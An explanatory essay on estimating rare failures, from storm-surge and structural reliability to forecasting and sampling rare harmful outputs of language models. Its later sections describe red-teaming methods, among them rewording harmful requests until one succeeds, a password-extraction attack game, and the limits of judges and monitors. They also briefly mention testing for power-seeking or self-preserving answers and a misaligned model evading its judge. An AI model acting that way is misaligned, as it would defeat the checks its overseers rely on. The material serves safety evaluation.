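Later studies estimated the shape of the tail from the data, using the extreme value formula described earlier. In *Improving 10⁴-year surge level estimates*, Van den Brink, Können and colleagues (2004) fitted the formula to 117 annual maxima of the surge, the height of the water above the predicted tide, at Hoek van Holland, near Rotterdam. Their best estimate of the 10,000-year surge was 3.78 m, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 m to 6.4 m. The lower end is about the height of the surge that flooded the Netherlands in 1953, and nobody knows of a physical process that would keep a surge below the upper end.

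A simulation shows how much of this uncertainty comes from short records alone. Van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh, in *The reliability of extreme surge levels*, simulated 5,336 years of North Sea weather and cut them into 46 records of 116 years each. The simulated climate was the same throughout, so every record had the same true 10,000-year surge. Estimates of that surge at the port of Delfzijl ranged from 4.5 to 17 m, with a median of 8.5 m.

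Simulated weather can also extend the real record. ECMWF's old seasonal forecasts contain storms that could have happened but didn't. By May 2004 these forecasts covered a total of 1,569 simulated years, and using them narrowed the interval at Hoek van Holland from 3.5 m to 0.84 m, while the best estimate barely changed. The narrower interval includes only sampling error, so it is reliable only if the weather model produces extreme storms as often as the atmosphere does.

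Meanwhile, the standards have become more demanding. De Valk and van den Brink (2024) report in *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data* that the standards now allow coastal flooding at most once in 5,000 to a million years, depending on the location. Because waves can cause a flood even at a lower water level, and designers have to allow for other uncertainties, they need estimates of water levels with return periods of ten million years. De Valk and van den Brink estimated the shape of the tail from more than 8,000 simulated years, and its position and scale from tide gauges. With this method, a model whose winds are all 10% too strong causes little error, because the measurements correct the scale.

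Their method reduced the uncertainty in the ten-million-year level by a factor of 2.4 on average. The extra data alone could have reduced it by a factor of about 7.6, but they had to allow for weather-model errors that affect the shape, and they could only crudely estimate the size of those errors. The ten-million-year level also applies only if the climate stays as it was in 2019. It is a design figure for today's coast, and the period is too long for anyone to check it by observation.

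### How the assumed tail changes a computed failure probability

A structure fails when the load exceeds its strength. *Structural Reliability Methods* (Ditlevsen and Madsen, 2005) defines the safety margin as the difference between the greatest load engineers expect and the load at which the structure fails. Both loads are uncertain, so an engineer can give each a distribution and calculate a failure probability.

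The calculated failure rate depends heavily on the type of distribution. Suppose a type of beam has a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and each beam carries a load of 60. The table compares three distributions with that mean and standard deviation. The Weibull distribution is the extreme value distribution for the weakest link in a chain.

| Assumed distribution of strength | Beams weaker than 80 | Beams that fail at 60 | Safety factor for 1 failure in a million |
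|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1.4% | 1 in 5 million | 1.6 |
| Normal | 2.3% | 1 in 32,000 | 1.9 |
| Weibull | 3.9% | 1 in 830 | 3.0 |

An engineer who breaks 100 beams should find one, two or four weaker than 80, depending on the curve. That difference is too small to identify the curve reliably, but the failure probabilities differ by a factor of about 6,000. The last column gives the ratio of mean strength to load that would reduce failures to one in a million.

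Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, called the choice of distribution arbitrary and found the problem most severe when designers demand high reliability and have little data. *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, likewise notes that results can be very sensitive to the type of distribution and that settling the type takes unrealistically large amounts of data. The committee's model code for reliability calculations therefore standardizes the choice, so engineers normally use the same type of distribution for the same kind of load or material.

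A standardized calculation is useful for comparing designs even if the probability it gives is wrong. Lowering the load from 60 to 50 makes the beam safer under all three curves. Engineers can also calibrate the method by choosing a target probability that reproduces, on average, the designs that have worked well in the past. On a purely formal reading, the probability then has no meaning outside the procedure, and a code that assumes wider distributions and sets a laxer target is just as good.

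JCSS finds this reading hard to maintain, because engineers also want to update the figures with new data and weigh safety against cost. It prefers to treat the probabilities as degrees of belief, which should be right on average over many decisions. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* explains that engineers often call such values "nominal" or "notional", as a reminder that they depend on a model and the available observations. The JCSS figures also leave out gross errors, such as misreading a drawing. The committee calls these errors one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from actual failure frequencies.

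Nominal failure probabilities are unreliable for comparing designs with different kinds of tail. A steel beam and a ceramic beam with the same nominal probability may have very different real probabilities of failure if the standard curve suits only the steel. Similarly, an OOD detector's nominal false-alarm rate can help an engineer compare two settings of one detector, but it is a poor basis for comparing detectors that use different scores.

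### Safety factors, redundancy and safe states

When engineers can't establish the tail of a distribution, they add protection that depends less on knowing it. The oldest kind is a safety factor, which makes the structure stronger than the expected load requires. Ditlevsen and Madsen stress that theory alone can't determine how large the margin should be, so the profession relies on accumulated experience, including experience of past failures.

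A safety factor works because a beam that holds a load of 100 will also hold a load of 60. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this reasoning requires a system that behaves continuously and an identifiable stress that engineers can increase in a test. Software usually meets neither condition. It fails under specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and a program that handles a million records correctly can still fail on an empty one.

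A redundant system can keep working after one of its parts fails. In structures, redundancy takes the form of alternate load paths, which keep the failure of one component from directly bringing down the whole. JCSS's *Reliability* calls such a component "fail safe". In machines, redundancy can greatly reduce the calculated failure rate. If two pumps each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on 1 demand in a million.

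Common-cause failures invalidate this calculation. If 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flooded basement, both fail on about 1 demand in 20,000. Adding a third pump in the same basement hardly changes that figure. Engineers therefore separate redundant parts physically and give them separate power supplies.

Separate teams can write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but this doesn't remove design errors that the versions share. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with one run a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that a majority fails together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

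John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each to test whether the versions failed independently. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose teams that never communicate each write a version, 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of these and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000, but two versions fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

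A clean test record isn't good evidence of independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, about 1,000 times as often as independence implies. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure.

Trains and reactors have a safe state, because a train can halt and a reactor can shut down. A separate protection system has to work only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers don't have to show as low a failure rate for it. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, showing that rate takes 30,000 test demands without a failure, which is feasible. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year, a protection system with that failure rate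 would fail to shut it down about once in 10,000 years, and other barriers have to supply any further safety. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state.

Engineers can also limit the load. A weight limit on a bridge replaces the uncertain tail of lorry weights with a known maximum, as long as drivers obey it.

### What carries over to learned components

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how engineering safety practice applies to machine learning. Developers usually present a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. For a vehicle or robot, that environment is called its operational design domain, such as motorways in daylight. The safety claims hold only inside this domain, so the system has to detect when it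 has left, and the paper assigns out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to this purpose.

A traffic-sign detector for European cars can fail on a sign for three reasons. The sign may be outside the detector's domain, such as a Chinese sign. It may be a rare European sign with too few examples in the training data. Or the model may have failed to learn a sign that the training data do contain. A score based on distance from the training data is most likely to flag the Chinese sign, although checking the car's location would be simpler. The score is unlikely to flag the unlearned sign, because the training data include similar pictures.

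Operating limits and margins do transfer to machine learning where designers can express the danger as a physical quantity. Designers can use them without knowing the tail of the network's error distribution. For example, a car's computer can measure and limit its speed, and halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. If the detector works well up to 60 m, the designer can keep the braking distance below 40 m, which leaves a margin for late detections. The car can also carry a radar that fails for different reasons than the camera, and pull over when the two disagree.

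The opposing view is that a system with open-ended inputs has no defined load to design for. A test engineer can put one and a half times the expected weight on a bridge, but nobody can define a street scene one and a half times as difficult as the hardest one expected. Measurable properties such as brightness or fog account for only part of what makes an image hard. In the runway-landing tests described earlier, a blur that hardly changed the monitored image properties nearly doubled the error rate. Hodge and colleagues note that at the highest level of driving automation, the operational design domain is the whole real world. A limit on operating conditions then can't exclude any input.

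Safety margins work for a car's braking, because physics connects the tested speeds with the untested ones, but not for recognizing what is on the road, where a small change in the image can change the system's answer. Designers can reduce the system's dependence on recognition, but a car that never relied on it would have to stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags. Hodge and colleagues quote a judgement that current safety practices and standards don't adequately address autonomous systems.

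The rule of three still applies when developers add a monitor. If a network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the monitor must catch 99% of those failures to bring the rate down to one in a million hours. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, developers need to see it catch 300 failures without missing any. At one failure in 10,000 hours, collecting 300 takes 3 million hours, as long as testing the combined system directly. Developers can save time by provoking failures in simulation, but the result then depends on how closely the simulated failures resemble real ones.

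After a network is retrained, test results from the old version no longer directly show how safe the new one is. Suppose the target for a driverless car is less than one fatal crash in 100 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need six years without a fatal crash to show that it meets the target. If the developer replaces the network every three months, each version covers about 12.5 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, that is enough to show only a rate below one in about 4 million miles. Counting the earlier versions' miles requires an argument that the new network is at least as safe as the old ones. Small changes and a fixed set of regression tests support that argument, but a retrained network can change its answer on any input, including ones the tests don't cover.

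## Rare failures of language models at the scale of deployment

The driverless fleet in the last section took six years to cover 300 million miles. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models receive billions of queries every day, so users run into even very rare failures. This makes the sixth premise, that the remaining failure rate is negligible for the number of uses, especially hard to meet.

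### From one failure in a million to one a day

If each use fails independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nε)

If a model fails on one in a million queries and receives a million queries a day, it will fail once a day on average (nε = 1), and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%. The table shows how this changes with the failure rate. The last column applies the rule of three.

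| Failure rate | At least one failure in a day | At least one failure in a year | Failure-free tests needed to show the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | over 99.9% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 97% | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 31% | 3 billion |

Real queries don't all have the same risk of failure. If query i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which depends almost entirely on the sum of the probabilities when each is small. A service where every query has a one-in-a-million chance of failing therefore has about the same daily risk as one where one query in 10,000 has a 1% chance of failing and the rest never fail.

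The two services look very different in testing, though. Suppose an engineer could measure the exact failure probability of each of 1,000 test queries. Any one query would reveal the problem in the first service, but there is a 90% chance that all 1,000 would be harmless in the second, in which case the engineer would measure zero risk.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested how much harmful behavior goes undetected when a model is judged on a single answer to each request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. They recorded one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. A separate judge model classified every answer as harmful or not.

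| Model | Requests answered harmfully, single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single-answer test found about five problem requests for Llama-3.1-8B, while the longer test found more than 230. Two models that tied on the single-answer test differed by ten percentage points on the longer one.

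With so many answers, the judge's errors matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The Olmo result suggests a lower error rate, because even if every flag on that model were false, 17.9% would correspond to about one false flag in 50,000 answers, assuming the errors were spread evenly over the requests. At that rate, false flags would account for only 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. But a judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

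The 74% is a share of openly harmful requests, each repeated 10,000 times, so it doesn't describe ordinary traffic. It is relevant to a determined user, because a request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 700 tries.

### Forecasting the worst query from its elicitation probability

A developer can't test billions of queries before release, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the riskiest queries in a large deployment from a small evaluation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model produces an unwanted behavior when given that query. An ordinary evaluation records only whether the behavior occurred. The elicitation probability is informative even if no failure occurs, since a query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is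 riskier than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.60. The score has no upper limit, so a curve of scores can rise indefinitely without giving a probability above 1.

1. Compute the score of each of m evaluation queries.
2. Keep the ten highest, and estimate the share of all queries that exceeds each one. With 1,000 queries, about 1 in 1,000 should exceed the highest score and about 10 in 1,000 the tenth highest.
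3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share on the other.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n deployment queries, and convert the score back into a probability.

A straight line on this plot means the tail is exponential, which is the case γ = 0 in extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues assume γ = 0 instead of estimating it.

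Suppose the line passes through a score of −2.0 for one query in 100 and −1.5 for one in 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in rarity then adds 0.5 to the score. The last column shows what a normal curve through the same two points would give.

| Share of queries | Score on the line | Elicitation probability, line | Elicitation probability, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
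| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | 13% |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 37% | 22% |

In this example, an evaluation of 1,000 queries would probably include none that fails much more than 1% of the time, but the line predicts that one query in a million fails more than a third of the time.

### The same scores under a normal curve

For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal curve to the same scores, using the mean and standard deviation of the whole evaluation set. This applies the reasoning behind a sigma threshold to language model risk.

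Jones and colleagues' main test covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for the instructions. The researchers used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast results on separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They did this for two of Anthropic's Claude models and for versions of those models without safety training. In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the model's probability of producing one specific harmful text, which can be computed exactly with a single pass through the model.

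The normal curve underestimated the risk of the worst deployment query 72% of the time, and the tail fit did so 34% of the time. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Error, tail fit | Error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
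| Chance of any failure, one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row is the closest to a sigma threshold, because it shows forecasts of how often a score crosses a fixed threshold. In that row, the normal curve was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, compared with 6 to 7 for the tail fit. Its forecasts of the worst score were only moderately too low, but a normal tail falls so steeply that a small error in the score produces a very large error in the frequency.

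The normal curve also did worse here than in the worked example because it was not constrained to match the highest scores. Its mean and standard deviation come mostly from ordinary queries, which may contain little information about the riskiest ones.

The tail fit still made some very large errors. Its forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the remaining forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Many of these errors have no practical effect because the risks were often tiny, and confusing 10⁻³⁰ with 10⁻²⁶ changes no decision. Measured in plain probability, both methods' average errors were below 0.02. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten, a figure that Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* highlights.

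The probability of one exact text understates the risk, since a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The average error of the forecasts was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

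Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary instructions instead of attempts at misuse. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, such as to act as a sales assistant, and measured how often the model chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. On single questions, the tail fit's average error for the worst system prompt was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the normal curve. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods had similar errors. This may be because averaging tends to bring scores closer to a normal distribution.

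Each of these deployments was at most about a thousand times the size of its evaluation set, because Jones and colleagues had to be able to measure the true answer. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 90,000 queries to a billion extends the line by another four powers of ten, even though the extra distance looks short on a logarithmic plot.

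### Three ways the straight line goes wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) mathematically derives three sources of error in this forecast. Chance causes error even when the tail is perfectly straight. The other two sources depend on the model and the queries.

Sampling error usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that one query in 1,001 scores above the highest of 1,000 sampled scores, but the true rarity of that highest score varies from sample to sample and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The assumed rarity of the tenth-highest score is much more accurate. The fit therefore places the ten scores over too narrow a range of rarity, which makes the line too steep.

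In the worked example, a forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 would average −0.04, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 35%. The highest of 100,000 scores would actually average −0.37, or 23%, so the forecast would be too high on average. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that the tail fit underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. The bias grows by about the same amount with each further factor of ten, so it would be larger for a deployment of billions of queries. A different formula for the assumed rarities can remove the average bias, but individual forecasts would still vary by chance.

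The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, because the true scores then curve below the line, and too low if the tail is heavier, because they curve above it.

The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that the evaluation set happens to lack. If a fraction ε of queries belongs to this kind, the chance that it is absent from m evaluation queries but present among n deployment queries is

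(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

If one query in 10,000 is of a rare kind, there is a 90% chance that an evaluation of 1,000 queries includes none of that kind while a deployment of 100,000 includes at least one. The ten highest evaluation scores then all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them describes only those queries. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a better forecasting method can't solve this when the ordinary queries' scores contain almost no information about the rare kind. A more flexible curve, such as a generalized Pareto distribution, has the same limitation.

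### What real conversations do to the forecast

To test the forecast on real conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They selected 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in the dataset and measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made their forecasts from 44 prompts.

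Every model had a deployment size at which the forecast was typically too low. At each model's worst size, the true probability for the riskiest prompt was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. Choosing the worst size for each model makes the method look worse than it usually is, and 44 prompts is a small sample, but an engineer wouldn't know in advance which deployment sizes to distrust.

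Schwarzer and Niekum also computed other scores on WildChat conversations and forecast the highest score in a deployment ten times the size of the evaluation set. The table gives the average forecast error, with positive numbers for forecasts that were too high. One unit is how much the highest score typically rises when the number of queries grows 2.7-fold. A perfectly straight tail would give 0.79 in every column.

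| Score | 1,000 evaluation prompts | 5,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | +0.58 | +1.85 | +0.99 |
| Toxicity rating | +1.09 | +2.46 | +0.95 |
| Offensive first word | −2.53 | +0.35 | +3.38 |
| Improbability of the answer, average per token | +1.71 | +0.83 | +0.60 |
| Improbability of the answer, total | +1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

A larger evaluation set doesn't reliably improve the forecast, because it also moves the fit to a different part of the tail. As the set grew, only the average improbability per token moved steadily towards the value for a straight tail. The forecast for offensive first words went from too low to too high, while the forecast for total improbability went from too high to too low.

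Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some of the scores have an upper limit, which the highest deployment scores approach but the straight line passes. A bounded test distribution produced the same kind of errors, but the results changed so much with the size of the evaluation set that Schwarzer and Niekum don't count this check as confirmation.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the forecast error.

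A model can become easier to predict because it has become more dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new tests rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses a prompt's score to adjust the model only when doing so would lower that score.

The main language-model test was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. The prompts included a few especially effective attacks, rare enough that an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 8. Training that only minimized the risk of a leak lowered that risk about as much as the method did,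 but reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for higher reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. When both methods also corrected their forecasts using past errors, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

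In the first attempts on WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models stopped giving usable answers and mostly produced asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method. With a gentler version, which limits how far training can move the risk scores, the model answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

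The method requires a large set of scored prompts that already includes the rare kinds of failure, so it can't prepare a model for failures of a kind its developers have never seen. It also needs a risk score that is hard to lower without making the model safer. Schwarzer and Niekum scored only the first token of each answer, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the answer. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer answers from one trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training.

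### Importance sampling: measuring a rare failure directly

Every forecast of this kind starts from elicitation probabilities, and measuring a small one by sampling takes many answers. If a failure occurs about once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 500 will most likely contain no failures.

Importance sampling draws the answers from a comparison model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces answer x, and q(x) the probability that the comparison model does. The estimate is

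average over answers from the comparison model of [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. An answer that is 1,000 times as probable under the comparison model counts for only a thousandth. The estimate is right on average, provided that the comparison model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose that the comparison model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original model does so once in 10,000 times. Among 500 answers from the comparison model, about 50 are harmful. If each has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000, with a typical error of 13%. Sampling the original model directly would take about 560,000 answers to reach the same precision.

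In practice the weights vary, so a few answers can dominate the estimate and the gain is smaller. Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure entirely. If half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the comparison model almost never gives, 500 samples will probably include none of that kind, and the estimate will be about half the true value. The error bar will still look small because the samples will vary little.

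Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, too few to confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the evidence for these is indirect.

They then asked another language model to reword each request in 25 ways without changing its meaning. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% in the riskiest version. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. A low probability of a harmful answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model handles the topic safely.

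A final test used 30% of the reworded requests to predict how likely the other 70% were to contain a query above a given risk, and the predictions were accurate. This was easier than forecasting a real deployment because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

### Other estimators for rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the related problem of how often a random *input* makes a model choose a particular token as its output. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. They used very small models, with up to four layers, and simple random inputs such as strings of Spanish words, so they could find the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.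 These probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

Two of the estimators used importance sampling, with inputs chosen to make the target token more likely. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activity. The simpler one measured the gap between the target token's logit and the largest logit, and treated that gap as normally distributed to estimate how often it would close, with a few constants adjusted to fit the data. The other split the activity into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It then paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

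All four methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure. If only one long, unguessable phrase triggers a behavior, a search will probably miss it and estimate the probability as zero. Extrapolation doesn't need an example, but it depends on an assumption about the distribution. These results come from small models and single tokens, so they are weak evidence about complex failures in large models.

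The comparison also depends on how errors are penalized. Wu and Hilton used the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This asymmetry suits safety work, where an underestimate is usually worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another family of penalties.

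It also introduces an estimator that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one input in ten reaches the first level of a score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for nine levels, the final event has a probability of one in a billion. Each step only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single answer. Its method periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, so it doesn't need a comparison model.

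In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted methods that physicists use to simulate rare molecular events. They start with a complete text, cut it at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors unusual texts. They repeat this while varying how strongly the rule favors such texts, then reweight the results to estimate how often the unmodified model would produce them.

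*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests its method on an 8-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, the corpus of simple stories also used with the typo monitor in the first section, and looks for stories that are unusually hard to read. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generations were enough to study texts that the model would produce about once in a hundred trillion attempts. Ordinary sampling would need more than ten million times as many generations to expect even one such text.

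Readability suits these methods because it rises gradually, so the sampler can move towards the rare texts in small steps. It suits splitting an event into levels for the same reason. Harm may not rise gradually. If an answer is harmless until one sentence makes it dangerous, it is hard to tell which harmless answers are close to dangerous ones, and the sampler has little to guide it.

### Changing users and fallible judges

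All of these forecasts and estimates apply to a stated set of queries. Jones and colleagues rely on the fourth premise, that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest deployment score. In their example, the deployment contains, on average, two queries of a new, much riskier kind. In the password game, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts came from the others.

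Users also learn from each other. Suppose a wording succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If one person tries it once, the risk is negligible, but if the wording spreads online and 50,000 people try it, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only adversaries who don't adapt. A forecast based on past queries can't account for methods of attack invented later.

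Judges flag some acceptable answers and miss some failures. When failures are rare, most flags may be false, as with OOD detectors, but people can correct this by reading the flagged answers, if there are few enough. Missed failures are harder to correct. If a judge misses half of the failures at random, the estimated rate is half the true rate. But if it can't detect a certain kind of harm, the estimated rate for that harm is zero, however many answers it checks. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behavior that evades the judge.

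They also tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. Today's leading models reason at length and act over many steps. Angell and colleagues explain how importance sampling could extend to these cases, but for conversations it would need a simulated user, and the estimate's accuracy would depend on how realistic that user is.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep forecasting after release by measuring elicitation probabilities on real queries, refitting the line as new queries arrive, and estimating how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. This keeps the evaluation set close to current use and shows whether earlier forecasts were right. However, developers still get no warning of a new kind of query until someone has sent one.
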